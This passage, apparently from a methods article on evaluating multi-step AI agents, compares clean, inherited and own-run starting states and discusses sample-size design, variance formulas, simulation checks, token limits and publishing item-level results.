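| Inherited | From an earlier run | No | 180 of 360 | 0.50 |
| Clean | Built by the testers | No | 252 of 360 | 0.70 |

Everything else has to be the same. The agent gets the same instructions and the same check at the end of the step, and each extra run gets only as many tokens as its matched run had left. The order of the runs should be random. Zhao shuffled all the requests in each experiment and submitted them as one batch. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, ran the models one after another and the conditions in a fixed order, so a change in a provider's service partway through could look like an effect of the condition.

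### What the differences show

The 20-point gap between clean and inherited starts measures the harm done by the agent's own imperfect files. Unfamiliarity can't explain the gap, because the agent sees the files for the first time in both cases. The inherited files had passed the checks for steps 1 and 2, so those checks missed flaws that mattered later.

The 5-point gap between inherited files and the agent's own runs suggests that the transcript hurts slightly more than it helps. This is plausible, because an agent's earlier mistakes can mislead it. Sinha and colleagues manually reviewed annotated failures and estimated that this appeared to happen in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of simulated household tasks, although they caution that judging single steps in such tasks is subjective.

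But the runs that reach step 3 on their own are a selected group. In the earlier example of a two-step task, misread instructions lowered the success rate on each step from 90% to 50% in half the runs. A fresh start then succeeds 70% of the time, as in the table, but runs that have already passed two steps would succeed 81% of the time if their files were as good as those in the fresh start. In that case, the agent's own files and transcript lower its success rate by 36 points, not the 25 calculated from the table, and the transcript accounts for more than 5 of those points.

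More runs also reach step 3 on easy variants than on hard ones. Matching each extra run to runs on the same variant removes this problem, but a variant on which no run reaches step 3 adds nothing to the comparison.

A fourth condition would help to separate the effect of the files from that of the transcript. The testers would take a run that reached step 3, keep its transcript and replace its files with the clean ones. If the success rate rose from 45% to about 80%, the files would be the main problem. If it barely moved, the cause would be something in the transcript, such as an incorrect assumption the agent still relies on. However, the transcript would no longer quite match the files.

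Researchers already run agents from a saved or restored state for other purposes. *SPROUT* (2026), a training method for coding agents, saves the file system and the matching transcript after every turn so that several new runs can continue from the same point. It bans background processes so that everything worth saving is on disk. *When to Forget* (2026) restores a state by replaying the agent's tool calls, checks that the result is identical, and then starts runs that differ only in how they show the agent an earlier failure.

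Most existing comparisons have only two of the three conditions. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents build a series of dependent software features. Scores averaged over 80% when each feature started from the correct code, but no agent scored above 38% when it built on its own earlier work. On one code library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The study had no inherited condition, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from flawed code and how much from the agent's long history.

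Li and colleagues found that the choice between clean and inherited starts can change which agent looks better. On DeepSWE, GLM-5.3-Flash beat Qwen-3.8-Flash by 17.8 points from a clean start but lost by 15.2 points from inherited states, all of them left by failed attempts.

### How many families, variants and runs

To test whether the 20-point gap could be chance, the testers can calculate the gap separately for each family. If the starting files made no difference, each family's gap would be equally likely to be positive or negative. So they flip the signs of the 20 families' gaps at random many times and count how often the average is as large as the real one. Zhao used this method to test whether models did worse on the same first steps when the task was longer. In one experiment, the model did better in the short version on 65 of 100 tasks and worse on 17, and random flips almost never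 produced a gap that large.

The precision of the gap depends on how much results vary between runs of the same variant and how much the effect of the files varies between families. Suppose variation between runs accounts for half the variance in results at step 3, and the effect of the files has a standard deviation of 10 points between families. The standard error is then about 3.5 points, and the 95% interval extends about 7 points either side. The 20-point gap is clearly real, but the 5-point gap could easily be zero. Doubling the runs would reduce the standard error to 2.9 points, and doubling the families would reduce it to 2.4.

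For an average success rate, the variance is

σ_F²/F + σ_V²/(FV) + σ_R²/(FVR),

where F is the number of families, V the variants per family and R the runs per variant. The three σ² terms are the variances between families, between variants of a family and between runs of a variant. The table uses 0.05, 0.075 and 0.125, which add up to the 0.25 expected for a success rate of 50%.

| Families | Variants per family | Runs per variant | Total runs | Standard error |
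|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 10 | 600 | 6.3 points |
| 20 | 10 | 3 | 600 | 5.6 points |
| 40 | 3 | 5 | 600 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 600 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 6.1 points |

With 20 families and three variants, a hundred times as many runs would barely improve the estimate, because noise between runs makes up only 5% of the variance at ten runs per variant. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, which tested 16 models on 99 programming problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. The models wrote each program in a single response, so the limit may be different for agents.

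New families usually cost much more than new runs, however. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs per problem, and the same reasoning with three levels gives

R = √(σ_R²/σ_V² × cost of a variant / cost of a run) and
V = √(σ_V²/σ_F² × cost of a family / cost of a variant).

If a run costs $10, a variant $600 and a family $3,600, the best design has three variants per family and ten runs per variant, as in the invented study. If software can generate and check variants for $20 each, about 16 variants per family with two runs each would be better.

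Testers don't know the variances in advance, so they need a pilot. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings by language models, describes the usual procedure: estimate the variance from each source, then calculate how precise other designs would be. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per problem for the pilot. With only one run per problem, testers can estimate the average but not how much of the variance is noise between runs.

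A test doesn't need to repeat every task. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) ran each of 880 coding tasks once and repeated a random 220 of them, for 1,100 outputs in total. Their intervals were a median of 30.6% narrower than those from the same number of runs chosen at random from all tasks. These intervals cover uncertainty about a fixed set of tasks and planned runs, not about new tasks.

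The number of tasks a test needs depends on its purpose. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed comparisons between agents on subsets of each benchmark's tasks. On AppWorld, 15% of the tasks were enough to reliably reproduce the full benchmark's decisions, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and on SWE-bench Lite even 95% left too many comparisons undecided.

### Checking the analysis on simulated data

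Before paying for any runs, the testers should check that their planned analysis can recover answers they already know. A simple model for the invented study is

log-odds of passing step j = m_jc − ξ − ε − δ,

where m_jc is the average for step j under starting condition c, ξ and ε are the extra difficulty of the family and the variant, and δ is the run effect. With only one agent, the model needs no separate terms for ability and lasting strengths.

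The check has four steps:

1. Choose true values for every part of the model, for example from a pilot.
2. Simulate the whole study, including runs that stop at their first failure and extra runs matched to those that continue.
3. Fit the planned model to the simulated results.
4. Repeat this 500 times and compare the estimates with the true values.

The estimates should average close to the true value, and about 475 of the five hundred 95% intervals should contain it. A count between 465 and 485 is consistent with chance. If only 420 intervals contain the true value, the intervals are too narrow, which can easily happen with just 20 families.

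One simulation should include the misread instructions but no harm from the agent's files or transcript. The success rate at step 3 would then be 81% for runs that reached it on their own and 70% for the other two conditions. An analyst who leaves out δ would conclude that the transcript raises the success rate by 11 percentage points, although it has no effect.

The testers should also simulate data that break the model's assumptions. Nguyen and Fithian's model, which includes family effects and correlated runs, is good for generating realistic final results, but it doesn't simulate individual steps. Such checks matter because a standard fit can be wrong, as in Zhao's simulation, where it showed a falling hazard although the true hazard was constant.

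Sometimes the simulation shows that no analysis could work. For example, testers usually can't tell from final results whether a longer task made the early steps harder, no matter how many runs they do, so they would need to add a checkpoint.

### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is a table with one line for every attempt at a step. The invented study would produce 3,606 lines if 480 runs reached step 2, 360 reached step 3 and 162 reached step 4. Three of them might look like this:

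| Family | Variant | Run | Step | Start | Files from | Result | Tokens used | Reason for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | B | 4 | 3 | Own | Run 4 | Failed | 2.1 million | Wrong forecast |
| 7 | B | 4a | 3 | Inherited | Run 9 | Passed | 1.4 million | Step complete |
| 7 | B | 4b | 3 | Clean | Testers | Failed | 3.0 million | Token limit |

Readers can use this table to recalculate every rate and try other models. They also need to know the rules of the test:

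- How the scores treat unreached steps. Shao and colleagues recommend publishing the overall rate and the rate among runs that got far enough, which for step 3 are 27% and 45%.
- How often the agent may retry, and whether anyone tells it that an attempt failed.
- What a failure erases, since the analysis by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues shows how strongly this affects the number of attempts that a clean sheet covers.
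- The limits on tokens and time, and how many runs hit them at each step.
- How the testers calculated the intervals.

The intervals should allow for related tasks. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, resamples tasks and then runs within each task. The invented study would need to resample families first, as METR does, then variants, then runs. Stating how much of the evidence is independent also helps. *AGIBenchmark* explains that its 1,080 runs reuse 24 tasks, so they are not 1,080 independent problems, and that it can't estimate how much results vary when the same test is repeated.

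A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time the task would take a person. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon on a set of cyber tasks from about two hours to 14. No model completed "The Last Ones" with a limit below 30 million tokens.

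AISI recommends publishing success rates at several token limits instead of a single score. If success is still rising at the highest limit, the score there is a lower bound on what the agent can do. AISI is also working on "minimum informative budgets", the points beyond which more tokens no longer help the agent complete harder tasks.

Extra tokens help more on some tasks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that increasing tokens from one million to ten million raised success on a set of hard mathematics problems by about 12 points. On the software tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, an increase from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

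The same experiments show how much the rule on retries can affect measured success. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, letting models submit further answers raised success by 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they didn't. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, which is reasonable for someone who can check each answer but too generous for someone who has to rely on the last one.

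### Price, leaks and artificial states

The two extra starting conditions are expensive because they add 2,004 attempts at steps to the 1,602 in the 600 complete runs. A full evaluation on *SWE-Milestone* already costs about $500 with a model such as Claude Opus 4.5, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. Testers can save money by using the extra conditions only where they suspect a problem. Using them only at step 3 would add 720 attempts instead of 2,004.

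Testers can also stop early. AISI's software, optstop, ends sampling once an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. *Knowing When to Stop* reports tests with 200 questions and ten repetitions, in which optstop cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs without changing the overall conclusions. The software prompts testers to collect more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because the test may be meant to detect a single rare success. The savings may be smaller for agents, because the published tests used questions and writing tasks, and testers can rarely afford ten repetitions with agents.

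Publishing detailed results also risks putting test content into training data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that the benefits outweigh this risk. Its archive, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items. The archive helped expose a flaw in a test of basic deduction, where the questions fell into groups by correct answer, such as "wolf" or "sheep". Models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name, which an average score would have hidden.

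The paper proposes keeping some items secret, checking who gets access, or releasing the data after a delay. It also notes that the responses already exist, so most of the extra work is converting and checking them. For chained tasks, testers can go further by separating results from content. The table of step attempts contains no instructions, files or transcripts, so testers can publish it immediately, even for dangerous tasks, and restrict the rest. Outsiders could then check the statistics, but they would still need the content to check whether the tasks were fair and the scoring was correct.

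Artificial starting states can be unrealistic, since clean states may be too tidy and inherited ones lack the agent's usual notes and memory. To make them more realistic, testers can take clean states from the agent's own runs, after an expert has inspected the files and corrected any errors, and add to inherited states whatever notes the agent would pass on in real use. Even with these changes, a restart is not a complete run, so testers should still measure the full success rate on runs that start at the beginning.
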